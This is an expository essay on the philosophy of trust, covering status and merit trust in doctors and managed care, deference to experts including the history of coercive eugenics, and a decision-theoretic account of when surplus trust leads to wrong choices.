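# Status trust and surplus trust: trusting people and institutions more than they warrant

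## Trust, reliance and what makes trust warranted

Trust is an attitude that people take towards those they depend on. Someone who trusts a doctor, a bank or a government office acts as though they will do what she needs, while accepting that they may not. Philosophers ask what distinguishes trust from other kinds of dependence, and when it is warranted. Much everyday trust is based on the position a person or institution holds. The philosopher Allen Buchanan calls this status trust, and contrasts it with merit trust, which is based on an assessment of the particular person or institution. Surplus trust is the amount by which trust exceeds what the person or institution warrants.

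A woman goes to her doctor about a lump in her breast. The doctor sends a sample to a laboratory, reads the report and tells her that the lump is a cancer that has not spread. The woman cannot read a pathology slide or repeat the test, but she believes the diagnosis and starts to plan around it. She is the trustor, the party who trusts, and the doctor is the trustee.

### Relying and trusting

The woman also depends on the laboratory's microscope and the hospital lift, but most philosophers would say she relies on them without trusting them. Relying on them means only that she plans on their working. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, the usual view is that trust is reliance plus something more, and philosophers disagree about what that is.

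In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance by how people react when things go wrong, and concluded that to trust is to depend on another's good will. Immanuel Kant's neighbours could set their day by his regular habits. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were counting on his habit and not on his good will towards them. A patient whose doctor never opened the laboratory report, however, can say that the doctor betrayed her. As Baier wrote, "we can still rely where we no longer trust." Her example is a local shop where somebody has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers may have to go on buying there, and may count on the new security guards to deter poisoners, without trusting the people around them as they did before.

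The good will account of trust is contested, since people trust strangers without any view of how the strangers feel about them. Katherine Hawley proposed instead that the trustor takes the trustee to have a commitment and relies on her to meet it. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives her example of a colleague who habitually brings too much lunch to work and a man who eats what is left. He relies on the colleague but has no grievance on a day without leftovers. He would have one if the two had made a plan to eat together. Which account is right hardly matters for the patient and her doctor, but it matters more when the trustee is an organisation. Baier counted firms and nations among the parties that people trust, but it is hard to say what a firm's good will consists in and much easier to find out what the firm undertook to do.

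Trust is also usually described as a three-place relation, "A trusts B to do X". The task matters because a surgeon may be extremely trustworthy in the operating theatre and in nothing else. Bennett (2020), in *Should I Do as I'm Told?*, gives the case of a classicist whom one would believe about Greek etymology but not about bicycle repair, though one expects the same sincerity on both. The question "is this doctor trustworthy?" is therefore incomplete until someone adds what for. A few philosophers think that trust with no task attached is more basic, because an infant trusts its mother without any task in mind. They may be right about infants, but a patient's trust in a professional nearly always involves a task.

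In Baier's version, the third place is something the trustor cares about and leaves in the trustee's hands, along with some discretion over how to look after it. A patient wants her doctor to choose the right test, and she cannot specify it in advance. Baier noted that this discretion lets surgeons and plumbers who do bad work pass off the result as an honest judgement that turned out badly, and so keep the trust and the opportunity to do more harm.

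### Competence and commitment

Trust is an attitude that someone has toward a person or institution. Trustworthiness is a property of the person or institution being trusted. They must be both able to do what they are trusted to do and committed to doing it.

Hawley (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that being trustworthy takes knowledge, skill and self-control as well as the honesty and good will that people tend to think of first. She describes a very nice person who cannot refuse a request, takes on too much and does slapdash work at midnight, and another, just as nice, who overrates his own abilities. Neither is lying, but both are untrustworthy, as are people who tell others things they sincerely but wrongly think they know. Hawley suspects that many of us fail in these honest ways far more often than through deliberate deceit.

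If Hawley is right, evidence of good character is weaker evidence of trustworthiness than it seems. A doctor can be kind and truthful but twenty years out of date, and her patients can see her kindness for themselves while having very little evidence about her grasp of recent oncology. Character and competence are also connected. On Hawley's view, a trustworthy person avoids commitments she is not competent to meet, so someone who sincerely promises what she cannot do falls short of trustworthiness even before she fails to deliver.

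Trust can also be misplaced when the trustee has done nothing wrong. In Hawley's example, a person counts on a colleague to remind her about a meeting and is cross when no reminder comes, although the colleague never agreed to give one. This mismatch of expectations is not evidence against the colleague's trustworthiness, and the trustor would have avoided it by asking what the colleague had agreed to do.

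### Justified trust and well-grounded trust

"Warranted" trust can mean two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust justified when it is rational for the trustor, for instance because she has good evidence, and well-grounded when the trustee is in fact trustworthy. Trust can be both, only one, or neither, because the first depends on the trustor's reasons and the second on the trustee.

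| | The doctor is trustworthy | The doctor is not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| **The patient has good evidence** | The doctor has sound qualifications and a good record, and is as careful as they suggest. | The doctor has the same qualifications and record, but has lately stopped reading laboratory reports properly, and nobody has noticed. |
| **The patient has no good evidence** | The patient picks a doctor for his reassuring voice, and he happens to be excellent. | The patient picks a doctor for his reassuring voice, and he is incompetent. |

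The most important case is the patient at the top right, whose trust is reasonable but misplaced. A more careful person with the same information would have made the same judgment, so advice to think harder would not help her. She needs more information or a better doctor. Baier's point about discretion explains why her position is common. Much of what a patient knows about her doctor's work comes from the doctor, and a doctor who has grown careless is poorly placed to report it or has reasons not to.

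One outcome is weak evidence of whether trust was well-grounded, and a bad outcome alone cannot show that the trust was unjustified at the time. A good doctor will sometimes misread a report. An ordinarily reliable person can fail once by a fluke, and someone with a well-known record of unreliability can come through; the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes both cases.

Scholars disagree about how much evidence justified trust requires and whether the trustor must be able to cite it. On Russell Hardin's account, a rational trustor makes a rough estimate of how likely the other party is to prove trustworthy and revises it as new evidence arrives. Critics reply that people pick up on more cues than they can list, and some argue that trust is justified if it comes from a generally reliable process, even if the trustor can't describe that process. That seems too lenient when the stakes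 are high. A patient about to agree to chemotherapy, for example, should be able to give some reason for believing her doctor.

People can also have practical reasons to trust. A patient in an emergency room may be sensible to trust the staff because trust keeps her calm in a situation she cannot control. But this benefit is not evidence that the staff are competent, so it is better to keep it separate from evidential justification.

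### Believing an expert and following an expert

Suppose the doctor then recommends a treatment, as in a clinical case that *Judging Expert Trustworthiness* (Bennett, 2022) adapts. The patient is 43, recently divorced and newly back at work. Her doctor recommends surgery and radiation, then chemotherapy, which will mean months of great discomfort. She can, without inconsistency, accept everything the doctor has told her about the cancer, see no need for a second opinion on the facts, and still not take the recommendation as settling what to do. The doctor may have underestimated how much returning to work means to her, or considered only how to minimise the medical risk.

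Bennett's terms for the two attitudes are epistemic trust, which is believing something because the trusted person has said it is so, and recommendation trust, which is believing that one should do something because the trusted person has said one should. (He separates both from practical trust, as when a parent leaves a child with a babysitter and so stakes something important on how the babysitter behaves.) His argument that recommendation trust asks more of the expert begins with a principle of John Hardwig's about testimony. Write G(A, P) for "A has good reasons to believe P". The principle is (T), and (R) is its counterpart for advice:

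(T) If G(A, G(B, P)), then G(A, P).

(R) If G(A, G(B, A should do X)), then G(A, A should do X).

By (T), if a patient has good reasons to think that her doctor has good reasons for the diagnosis, then she has good reasons to believe it herself, even though she has never seen the slide. Bennett accepts that this helps explain how epistemic trust can be rational, but he argues that (R) is false. He imagines a doctor who advises a patient to sign a form refusing resuscitation, having seen too many resuscitation attempts fail or leave people with broken ribs and a few days to live. Those may be good reasons for the doctor to think the patient should sign. But a patient who believes that medicine must preserve life at all costs rejects the value they rest on, so they do not become good reasons for her.

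One might object that (R) is just (T) with a recommendation put in for P, so that anyone who accepts the first is stuck with the second. The natural reply is to limit (T) to matters of fact, where a good reason for one person is generally a good reason for another. Advice carries the adviser's values with it and needs a further condition, which Bennett supplies:

(R*) If G(A, G(B, X is in A's interest)), then G(A, A should do X).

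"Interest" is broad here. In the 2022 paper, Bennett speaks of the patient's values, which can include the welfare of other people. The doctor does not have to share those values, as long as she understands them and reasons from them when she gives advice. The patient therefore needs reason to believe that the doctor understands her values, as well as being competent and sincere.

Elizabeth Anderson proposed four signs by which non-experts can judge a scientist: credentials, honesty, willingness to answer objections, and agreement among experts. Bennett thinks that honesty and willingness to answer objections remain useful signs when the scientist gives advice. Neither credentials nor consensus shows that epidemiologists understand how a dying patient weighs risks. People who feel shut out by an educated elite may even see the consensus as a sign that the experts share priorities only with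 one another.

Two of Bennett's examples from the Covid-19 pandemic support his point, but a third is weaker. In the first, a citizen accepts the science but thinks the advice gives too little weight to liberty. In the second, a member of an ethnic minority suspects that a policy built around working from home suits office workers better than people in lower-paid service jobs. In the third, a citizen agrees with the experts' aim of protecting the health service but doubts their strategy, because she expects the economic damage to cut the service's future funding. Her doubt looks like a disagreement about economic facts, and her attitude could be described as ordinary epistemic trust that doesn't extend beyond the experts' field.

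A harder objection is that factual claims also depend on values. Someone who models an epidemic has to decide whether it is worse to overestimate infections or to underestimate them, and she cannot settle that from the data alone. Bennett grants this but replies that a citizen can agree with the caution built into the model and still disagree with the policy that officials derive from it. That seems right, though it makes the line between the two kinds of trust less clear than the definitions suggest. "This treatment is safe" falls on both sides of the line, since the speaker reports a level of risk and implies that the risk is low enough to accept.

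### Trusting and checking

If the patient's trouble is that she lacks information, checking is the obvious remedy, but many philosophers see a tension between checking on people and trusting them. Trusting someone means accepting some vulnerability and leaving them some freedom of action. Past a certain threshold, the more the trustor monitors and constrains the other person, the less she trusts them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who trusts someone to drive straight home and then secretly follows the car the whole way. He no longer seems to trust the driver. Buying extra insurance before lending a teenager the car is different, because insurance limits the damage if things go wrong without monitoring or constraining the teenager.

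Baier wrote that trust is "a fragile plant, which may not endure inspection of its roots", even when the roots were healthy. She advised against testing trust that nobody has cause to suspect, but admitted that this is a very risky bet on the justice of the system one lives in. *Baier's Hume*, a commentary on her work, includes two opposite failures from her list of the ways trust can go bad. Trust can dwindle into constant checking and testing, or it can grow excessive because the trustor fears that any check would be an insult.

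Checking can conflict with trust and still be wise. The man following the car has lost his trust, but he knows where the driver went. When a person stands to lose a great deal, common sense favours looking into whatever makes her so vulnerable, even if she is left with something closer to reliance than trust. The patient does not have to do the checking herself. If the hospital has a second pathologist re-read a sample of slides, she can go on treating her doctor as she did before, but she is then also trusting the hospital to choose a competent pathologist and act on the findings.

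## Trust in a position and trust in a record

A patient seeing a doctor for the first time knows little about him except that he is a doctor. If she believes his diagnosis for that reason, she has status trust in him and would have believed any other doctor. If she believes him because she asked how many such cases he has treated and found his answer convincing, she has merit trust. Most people's trust in their doctor is probably a mix of the two. Buchanan set out the distinction in *Trust in Managed Care Organizations* (2000), an article about American health plans in which he argued that people might lose status trust in physicians without being worse off.

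*A conceptual analysis of trust in medicine* (Wolfensberger, 2016), a thesis by an experienced head and neck surgeon, illustrates the difference with two patients, modelled on real cases, who each find a small, painless lump in front of one ear. The first patient's doctor, in the 1970s, examines the lump, tells her that it is almost certainly benign and recommends removing it. She agrees after a short talk with her family. The second patient, in the present day, has an ultrasound, a needle biopsy and a scan, and searches the internet. She asks the surgeon whether he has done this operation before, which is a question about his competence. She may also ask whether he would recommend it if she had no private insurance, which is a question about his commitment to her.

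Patients with merit trust and patients with status trust both want a surgeon who is competent and has their interests at heart. According to Wolfensberger, they differ in who checks the surgeon. A patient with merit trust assesses the surgeon herself and counts on outside institutions to punish misconduct. A patient with status trust leaves both to the medical profession, which trains its members, sets their standards and disciplines them. Status trust is therefore only as good as how well the profession polices itself. Wolfensberger thinks that doctors argue in a circle when they claim to deserve trust because they are professionals, since doctors also decide what being a professional requires. He agrees with Buchanan that professional status does not justify trust on its own.

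### The accusation against managed care

Managed care refers broadly to health plans that hold down costs by limiting the care patients receive or the money doctors can spend on them. Some plans require a referral from a primary care doctor before a patient can see a specialist, which is known as gatekeeping. Under utilization review, the plan examines a proposed treatment and may refuse to pay for it. Plans may also pay doctors in ways that reward ordering less, and many restrict which doctors a patient can choose. The bioethicist Mary Varney Rorty says managed care organisations became major players in 1994, when President Clinton's health plan failed and they took on an explicit mandate to contain rising costs.

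Critics charged that managed care eroded patients' trust in physicians, and that its financial pressures compromised physicians' fiduciary obligation, the duty to act in the patient's interest. David Mechanic wrote in *Changing Medical Organization and the Erosion of Trust* (1996) that the new arrangements increasingly set doctors' interests directly against those of their patients. He also accused some companies of deceptive marketing and kickbacks. The two charges are separate, because patients can lose trust in doctors who treat them as well as ever, or keep trusting doctors who have begun to skimp on care.

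Some evidence supports the charge about trust. Relias Media's *Physicians must act quickly to regain lost trust from patients* describes a national survey of 170,000 households in which 18.3 per cent of respondents had a "very high" level of trust and confidence in their physicians, down from 26.8 per cent in 1998. The article blames pressure from managed care. *A model of contributors to a trusting patient-physician relationship*, a 2024 review, also links managed care with mistrust. But managed care cannot be the whole explanation, because the public also lost confidence in universities, churches and the Supreme Court, as Wolfensberger points out. He therefore doubts that doctors simply got worse, since so many different institutions are unlikely to have deteriorated at the same time.

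The household survey also cannot show which kind of trust people lost. Some respondents may have stopped assuming that any doctor would put them first, and others may have lost trust in their own doctor after a bad experience. Buchanan's answer to the critics depends on that difference.

### How much status trust is worth

Buchanan claims that the value of status trust in physicians is "probably overrated and certainly underdocumented". The claim that it is underdocumented is easier to defend. Researchers have linked trust to many benefits, and *Consumer satisfaction with primary care provider choice and associated trust* (2006) lists several, including patients taking their medicines, better therapeutic effects and fewer malpractice claims. But a patient who trusts her doctor after twenty years of good care and a patient who trusts him because he wears a white coat can give the same answers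 on a questionnaire. So if patients who trust their doctors take more of their medicines, researchers cannot tell from that alone whether status trust contributed.

Kao, Green and colleagues (1998) came closer to separating the two when they surveyed 292 patients of Atlanta physicians. Sixty-nine per cent said they completely trusted their physician to put their needs above everything else, yet about two-thirds of all respondents did not know how their physician was paid. Patients who trusted completely without knowing this had little evidence about whether money influenced their physician's advice. Their trust looks like status trust, though some may have had other evidence from years of watching how the doctor treated them.

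In the same survey, patients trusted their physician more if they had known him longer or felt that they had had enough choice of physician. Status alone cannot explain these differences, because every physician in the study had the status of a doctor. The differences may not reflect merit trust either, because a long relationship can make a doctor familiar without giving the patient much evidence of his skill.

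It is harder to say whether status trust is overrated, because researchers have not established how much good it does. It plainly helps someone who needs treatment before she has time to find out anything about the doctor. A better test would ask patients about a doctor they have never met, vary what they know about him, and track what they do with his advice.

### Whether merit trust can replace it

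Buchanan adds that the erosion of status trust may do no harm if well-founded merit trust grows at the same time. If patients stop believing doctors simply for being doctors and instead learn which ones are careful, they still have doctors they can trust, and they are safer because they can avoid the careless ones they would previously have trusted. This is hard to dispute, provided that merit trust does grow.

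Wolfensberger argues that it often does not come true, because patients cannot judge a physician's merit. He considers how they might try. Kindness and availability may indicate that a doctor is committed, but Buchanan himself warned that caring behaviour does not guarantee that a doctor will act on the commitment. Many patients say they trust their doctor because he is a good man, but Wolfensberger doubts that they can judge character well or that good character brings medical skill. A patient who has known her doctor for a long time knows how he handled her past complaints, but her next illness may be much more serious. She can also ask other people, but she needs to know how they formed their opinions, and usually she does not.

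His account of the ear operation shows how much a patient would have to assess. The surgeon needs to know the published evidence on these tumours and have enough experience to feel whether the lump is firm and mobile, as a benign one usually is. During the operation, the surgeon has to follow the facial nerve through the gland and separate it from the tumour without tearing the tumour's capsule, because a tear can spread cells that later grow back. He also depends on a pathologist, who depends on a technician. The patient will see almost none of this, and she will be under anaesthetic while the surgeon works around the nerve, the step that matters most to her face.

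The outcome may not help her either. *Codifying Physicians’ Fiduciary Duty to Rebuild Patient-Physician Trust in China* (2026) describes medical care as a credence good, economists' term for something whose necessity or quality the buyer cannot readily judge even after receiving it. Most tumours of this kind never become malignant, so a patient who has hers removed will usually never learn whether she needed the operation, even if she recovers well.

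Wolfensberger concludes that merit trust has not made up for the status trust that patients have lost, so trust as a whole has declined. He thinks this is harmful because doctors who sense mistrust order tests to protect themselves, patients pay for second opinions, both sides become more anxious, and officials impose audits and paperwork in the mistaken belief that these will restore trust.

His reply is right that patients can see little, but it sets a very high standard. As the three-place account of trust implies, a patient seldom needs to know that a doctor is trustworthy in general. Wolfensberger concedes that a few pertinent questions are usually enough for a limited task, such as finding out whether a dentist can pull a wisdom tooth. He also treats the question "have you done this operation before?" as a sign of mistrust, but a patient trying to form merit trust would ask it too.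 If the surgeon says he has done it two hundred times, she may have better reasons to trust him than the patient of the 1970s had.

A fall in total trust is also not bad in itself. Wolfensberger accepts that status alone does not justify trust, so a patient who stops trusting on status and cannot find evidence of merit has lost trust she did not have good grounds for. In *Managing patient trust in managed care* (2000), Huw Davies and Thomas Rundall say that high trust is not always justified, and they recommend combining efforts to build trust with ways for patients to check on their care. The 2024 review found that patients trusted their physicians more when they did not know how the physicians were paid, and that public disclosure of payments was associated with lower trust. Someone who wants trust to be as high as possible would therefore have a reason to keep patients ignorant. Buchanan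 wants trust to be well-founded, so he could count some of that lost trust as an improvement, provided that patients do not read corruption into harmless payments.

Wolfensberger does not compare the cost of the tests and second opinions with what patients lose when they trust bad doctors. Without that comparison, neither he nor Buchanan can say whether the change has been good for patients overall.

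### Medical ethics as a sign of merit

Traditional medical ethics requires doctors to do what is best for the patient they are treating. Buchanan argues that a physician's commitment to this ethic cannot be an adequate basis for patients' merit trust under managed care.

Suppose a doctor believes in putting each patient first, but her health plan pays her a bonus for keeping referrals down and can refuse to pay for scans. A patient who trusts her because of her ethics will expect her to order any scan that might help. She cannot promise that, however sincere she is. If she encourages the expectation anyway, she is making the kind of commitment that, on Hawley's account, a trustworthy person avoids.

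Wolfensberger agrees that doctors cannot always put the individual patient first, but he denies that managed care created the problem. Doctors quarantined plague victims to protect everyone else, and they have always had to divide their efforts among many patients. The older fee-for-service system also created a temptation, because a doctor who earns a fee for each service gains by recommending tests that the patient does not need. These points seem to strengthen Buchanan's conclusion. If a doctor's ethics cannot reassure patients about too little care under managed care or too much under fee-for-service, patients in both systems have reason to ask how the doctor is paid.

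The law could instead enforce the ethical commitment. *Codifying Physicians' Fiduciary Duty* recommends this for China and cites American precedents, among them *Moore v. Regents of the University of California*, which required physicians to disclose conflicts of interest, including economic ones. The argument for enforceable duties is that voluntary self-regulation has little force when patients cannot judge the service. Patients who can sue do not have to rely on the doctor's conscience alone. But they still have to discover the breach, and a doctor who discloses a bonus for ordering fewer tests still has a reason to order fewer.

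### Health plans competing for trust

If the individual doctor's ethics are not enough, patients might look to the organisation that sets the limits. Finally, Buchanan claims that managed care organisations can compete for merit trust under suitable public policy. For example, a plan might publish its rules for refusing treatment and show that it follows them, hoping to attract patients from plans that will not.

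For this to work, people have to choose plans on evidence. *Managed care members talk about trust*, an interview study of people enrolled in plans in southeast Michigan, starts from the concern that people may rely more on trust than on informed choice in complex and technical matters. If people join a plan because they already trust it, its popularity is not evidence that it is good.

Members also need some way to correct a bad plan. According to an article in The American Prospect, when consumers leave, the plan learns that something is wrong but very little about what it is or how to fix it. A 1973 federal law on health maintenance organizations, a common type of managed care plan, required an annual period in which members could switch plans but did not require the plans to give members any say.

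Someone also has to measure merit. Managed care plans argue that quality is difficult to measure, according to *Restoring Trust to Managed Care, Part 3* (Kirkman-Liff, 2003). They may be right, but a plan with poor results would have an incentive to say the same.

In 1999 health plans were making little effort to build trust, even in the areas most visible to patients. Mechanic and Rosenthal (1999), in *Responses of HMO medical directors to trust building in managed care*, surveyed the medical directors of 252 organisations when the industry was under intense public criticism. According to the summary in the Milbank Quarterly's *In this issue*, few organisations of any type had programmes to improve the interpersonal skills of doctors and nurses or to help physicians communicate better with patients. Such programmes might have raised trust, but a doctor with a better bedside manner is not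 necessarily more competent, and the plan can still refuse to pay for what she prescribes. Competition for trust helps patients only if plans have to become more trustworthy to win it.

Cochran, Kupersmith and McGovern (2000) also held, in *Justice, Allocation, and Managed Care*, that managed care organisations must build trust before they can do their work. But they suggested that where nobody can measure justice directly, trust and a sense of legitimacy must often serve as indicators of it. On Buchanan's view this is backwards, because an unjust plan would look just if its members trusted it for its familiar name. Kao and colleagues found that patients who trusted their managed care organisation were more likely to trust their physician too. A plan's reputation may therefore affect how patients see its doctors, or liking the doctor may make patients think better of the plan.

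Buchanan's claim holds despite these difficulties only because it includes the condition "under suitable public policy". At a minimum, that policy would have to require every plan to report comparable figures on refusals, complaints and results, because a plan that chose its own figures would publish the flattering ones. Patients would then be trusting whoever collects and checks the figures.

### Deference to doctors and scientists

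A patient who trusts a bad surgeon because of the surgeon's status mostly endangers herself, but when a whole society trusts its doctors and scientists this way, its mistakes may harm other people. Buchanan (2002) took up this wider problem in *Social Moral Epistemology*. The title is his term for the study of how institutions and social practices help or hinder people in forming the true beliefs they need to act rightly.

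People get most of their factual beliefs from others they treat as reliable, a practice Buchanan calls epistemic deference. Nobody could manage without it, but when a respected group is wrong, its error can spread to millions of people who can't test it. Buchanan's examples are the racist and eugenic beliefs that scientists and physicians helped to spread, including under the Nazis.

In Buchanan's *Institutions, Beliefs and Ethics* (2007), the case is coercive negative eugenics, which means using force to stop people judged unfit from having children. A common explanation is that eugenicists thought only about the good of society and forgot about individual rights. On Buchanan's account this is at best incomplete, because false factual beliefs and bad expertise helped people to explain the rights away. The reasoning went roughly like this:

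1. The state may restrict a person's liberty to prevent serious harm to others.
2. Feeble-mindedness, crime and poverty are hereditary, and the people who carry them are having enough children to do society serious harm.
3. Therefore the state may stop those people from having children.

Most people accept some version of the first premise and rely on it when they support quarantine. The second premise is false, but in the early twentieth century it had the authority of science. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the United States Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise a young woman named Carrie Buck. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover sterilisation. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould later argued that Buck had no mental disability.

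Under Germany's sterilisation law of 1933, special courts of one judge and two doctors decided who would be sterilised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the Nazis escalated their eugenic programme into the death camps, killing some six million Jews in the name of the nation's health. In the United States, involuntary sterilisations of women labelled "feeble-minded" did not officially end until the 1970s. California had the highest rate, and its victims included prison inmates, people in mental institutions and women considered bad mothers.

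Status trust helps to explain how such beliefs spread. A family that had good reason to believe its doctor about diphtheria was likely to believe him about heredity too, even though he might have known no more about the inheritance of crime than his patients did. The beliefs also spread because many people already held racial prejudices and were glad to hear them from a professor, and because in Germany a dictatorship silenced those who disagreed. It is hard to say how much less would have happened if people had deferred less to doctors and professors.

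Buchanan (2009), in *Philosophy and public policy*, argues that philosophers who work on practical questions spend nearly all their effort on finding sound moral principles, although people with sound principles can still do terrible things if others feed them false beliefs. He wants more attention to the ethics of believing and to the virtues, in both individuals and institutions, that guard against such beliefs. He does not exempt philosophers from suspicion, since the bad philosophy he wants his colleagues to fight includes some by accredited academics.

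### Choosing authorities and challenging them

Buchanan offers two remedies, developed most fully in *Political liberalism and social epistemology* (2004). One is that a society choose its authorities by objective qualifications instead of by class, race, sex or party loyalty. The other is a widespread willingness to challenge those authorities, which he calls limited epistemic egalitarianism. People with this attitude regard one another as capable of questioning experts and asking for reasons. The egalitarianism is limited because some people know more than others, and a sensible layperson will still defer to them most of the time. Michael Fuerstein, in *Epistemic Trust and Liberal Justification*, summarises Buchanan's argument as a defence of liberal societies through their commitments to free speech, meritocracy and egalitarianism.

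Avoiding misplaced trust requires both qualifications and challenges from outside a profession. Qualifications help people decide whom to believe. Without any standard of expertise, a confident crank would have as good a claim to be heard as a geneticist. But the members of a profession usually set its qualifications, and they can all share the same error, which outsiders can expose.

In a 2020 online forum at the University at Buffalo, the philosopher Stephen Kershnar objected that Buchanan's eugenics paper never shows that better institutions would have prevented the error. Even if eugenicists relied on bad science and misunderstood rights, he argued, it does not follow that more attention to institutions would have made them reason better. He added that somebody would have to decide which research is dangerous enough to need extra scrutiny. Buchanan might pick theories about race and intelligence,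 while an opponent might pick socialism. Kershnar also argued that if Buchanan wants scholars to do something other than publish their arguments and answer critics, it is unclear what that is, and if he wants only small changes to that procedure, the result hardly deserves a new name.

The complaint about the name does not matter much, since small changes to how experts are chosen and questioned might still prevent large errors. People can also be willing to challenge experts in general without drawing up a list of dangerous ideas. But Kershnar is right about the missing evidence, and the history is discouraging. The United States sterilised people against their will for decades, even though it had a free press, independent universities and contested elections. Many eugenicists had real qualifications in medicine or biology, so a rule that admitted only qualified experts would have let them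 in. Keeping them out would have required judging them on their record, meaning what they had shown about the inheritance of poverty and crime, rather than on their degrees.

Buchanan could answer that the United States had only part of what he recommends. Prison inmates and patients in institutions had the most reason to object to sterilisation but very little chance of being heard, so epistemic equality was missing where it was most needed. He could also point out that he only needs to show that liberal institutions make such disasters less likely or less severe. Comparing the United States with Nazi Germany gives a result consistent with that claim, but doesn't establish it, because the two countries differed in so many other ways.

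Kershnar thinks coercive eugenics was wrong because it was coercive. A firm rule against coercion would be a simpler safeguard, since it would hold whatever experts said about heredity, but few people hold such a rule without exceptions, and the exceptions make them rely on experts again. In the same discussion, Kershnar defended sterilising severely cognitively disabled people, partly because they might have severely disabled children, though he did not know whether there was a significant chance of this. Whether that reason is good depends on a fact about heredity that most people would have to take from an expert.

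Willingness to challenge experts can do harm when the experts are right. Wolfensberger cites physicians who struggle to persuade some people of the value of childhood vaccination, even with strong scientific evidence. Those people are challenging authority, as Buchanan recommends, and children can die of measles as a result. Buchanan's word "limited" excludes them in principle, because they are rejecting experts who have earned their authority. In practice, a parent still has to tell a sound challenge from an unsound one, and she may find the critics as hard to judge as the experts.

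## What it means to trust too much

If a parent deciding about a vaccine trusts the experts too much, her surplus trust is the amount by which her trust in them, for that task, exceeds what they warrant. The term is purely descriptive. What the experts warrant can be judged by how trustworthy they actually are or by the available evidence, so surplus trust has two measures, and anyone making a claim about it has to specify which one they are using.

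### Excess over trustworthiness and excess over the evidence

The woman with the lump trusts her doctor to read the laboratory report properly. Let p be how likely she thinks it is that he will. Let t be the actual chance, given his competence and commitment, and let e be the chance that her evidence supports. Then:

excess over trustworthiness = p − t

excess over the evidence = p − e

Suppose the doctor has a good record but has recently grown careless, and nobody has noticed. The patient's evidence supports a probability of 0.97 that he reads a report properly, and that is what she believes. He now reads only nine in ten properly, so her trust exceeds his trustworthiness by 0.07, but it doesn't exceed what her evidence supports.

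Now take the patient who chose a doctor for his reassuring voice and happened to find an excellent one. Her trust in him is also 0.97, but her evidence supports perhaps 0.60, and the true figure is 0.98. She is a lucky truster. She trusts him too much by 0.37 when measured against her evidence, but slightly too little when measured against the true figure.

A line of algebra connects the two measures:

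p − t = (p − e) + (e − t)

The term p − e is the trustor's own mistake, and e − t is how far her evidence misleads her. For the patient of the careless doctor, the whole 0.07 comes from misleading evidence. For the lucky truster, a mistake of 0.37 and evidence that understates the doctor's trustworthiness by 0.38 almost cancel out.

The lucky truster's mistake will matter if she repeats it. If her evidence supports 0.60, then about 60 in 100 of the doctors she chooses by voice will read her report properly, while she expects 97. Trust that exceeds the evidence may do no harm in a single case, but over many cases it tends to exceed people's trustworthiness too.

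Suppose a woman lends money to an old friend, almost certain that he will repay it. She then learns that he has failed to repay two other people, but she remains just as certain. Her trust has not risen, but the evidence for it has weakened, so she now has surplus trust measured against the evidence. Trust often goes wrong this way because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it tends to make people resist evidence against those they trust.

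Many people would still admire her. This may be partly because she knows things about him that a stranger does not, so her evidence supports more trust than it seems to. She may also lend him the money out of loyalty, without being certain that he will repay it. But suppose she has no special knowledge and is certain. She may still have a practical reason to trust him, like the patient who trusts emergency staff because it keeps her calm, and she may be a better friend for it, but her trust exceeds her evidence. Calling trust "surplus" therefore leaves open whether the trustor should have less of it. Some people trust beyond the evidence on purpose, hoping that the other person will live up to it.

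### When the excess changes a decision

Whether surplus trust does harm depends on what the trustor stands to gain and lose. The sociologist James Coleman gave a simple rule for this in a 1981–82 lecture, *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, and returned to trust in his 1990 book *Foundations of Social Theory*.

One of Coleman's examples comes from Hambros, a London merchant bank. On a Friday afternoon, a Norwegian shipowner called to say that an Amsterdam shipyard would not release his ship without £200,000 in cash. The manager arranged the payment within minutes, with no contract or paperwork. Coleman compares this to placing a bet. The manager knew how much the bank could lose, had a vaguer idea of what it could gain in future business, and had to estimate the chance that the shipowner would pay.

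Write G for the gain if the trustee performs, L for the loss if it does not, and p for the chance that it performs. If declining to rely on the trustee brings neither gain nor loss, then relying on it has an expected result of pG − (1 − p)L. The trustor should rely if this is greater than zero, or in Coleman's form:

p/(1 − p) > L/G

Rearranging gives a threshold for p:

p > L/(G + L)

The rule assumes the trustor neither likes nor dislikes risk for its own sake. A cautious person would want a chance above the threshold.

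Suppose a regulator must decide whether to accept a manufacturer's word that a new boiler is safe. If the regulator accepts, the public gains 1 unit if the boiler is safe and loses 19 if it is not, so accepting is worthwhile only if the chance that it is safe exceeds 19/20, or 0.95. The regulator puts that chance at 0.97, so it accepts and expects 0.97 × 1 − 0.03 × 19 = +0.40. But if the true chance is 0.90, the expected result is 0.90 × 1 − 0.10 × 19 = −1.00, and the regulator would have done better to refuse.

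If the loss is 4 instead of 19, the threshold falls to 4/5, or 0.80, and both the regulator's belief and the true chance are above it. The regulator still overestimates the manufacturer by 0.07, but knowing the truth would not change its decision. The table also includes a regulator that trusts too little.

| Believed chance | True chance | Loss if unsafe | Threshold | Decision | Result the regulator expects | True expected result of accepting |
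|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.90 | 19 | 0.95 | Accepts | +0.40 | −1.00 |
| 0.97 | 0.90 | 4 | 0.80 | Accepts | +0.85 | +0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 19 | 0.95 | Refuses | 0 | +0.40 |

Surplus trust leads to the wrong choice only if the threshold lies between what the trustor believes and what is true. A large possible loss makes this more likely when the trustee is good but not excellent, because it pushes the threshold towards 1, where a few percentage points determine the choice. It also makes each point of surplus trust inflate the expected result more. An overestimate of 0.07 inflates it by 0.07 × (G + L), which is 1.40 when the loss is 19 and 0.35 when it is 4.

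Under Coleman's rule, more information about the trustee is most useful when the trustor's estimate is close to the threshold, because it could change her decision. A trustor who sees a 0.97 chance that the trustee is trustworthy, when she needs only 0.80, has little reason to look further, and if her estimate is badly wrong she may not find out until the trustee fails.

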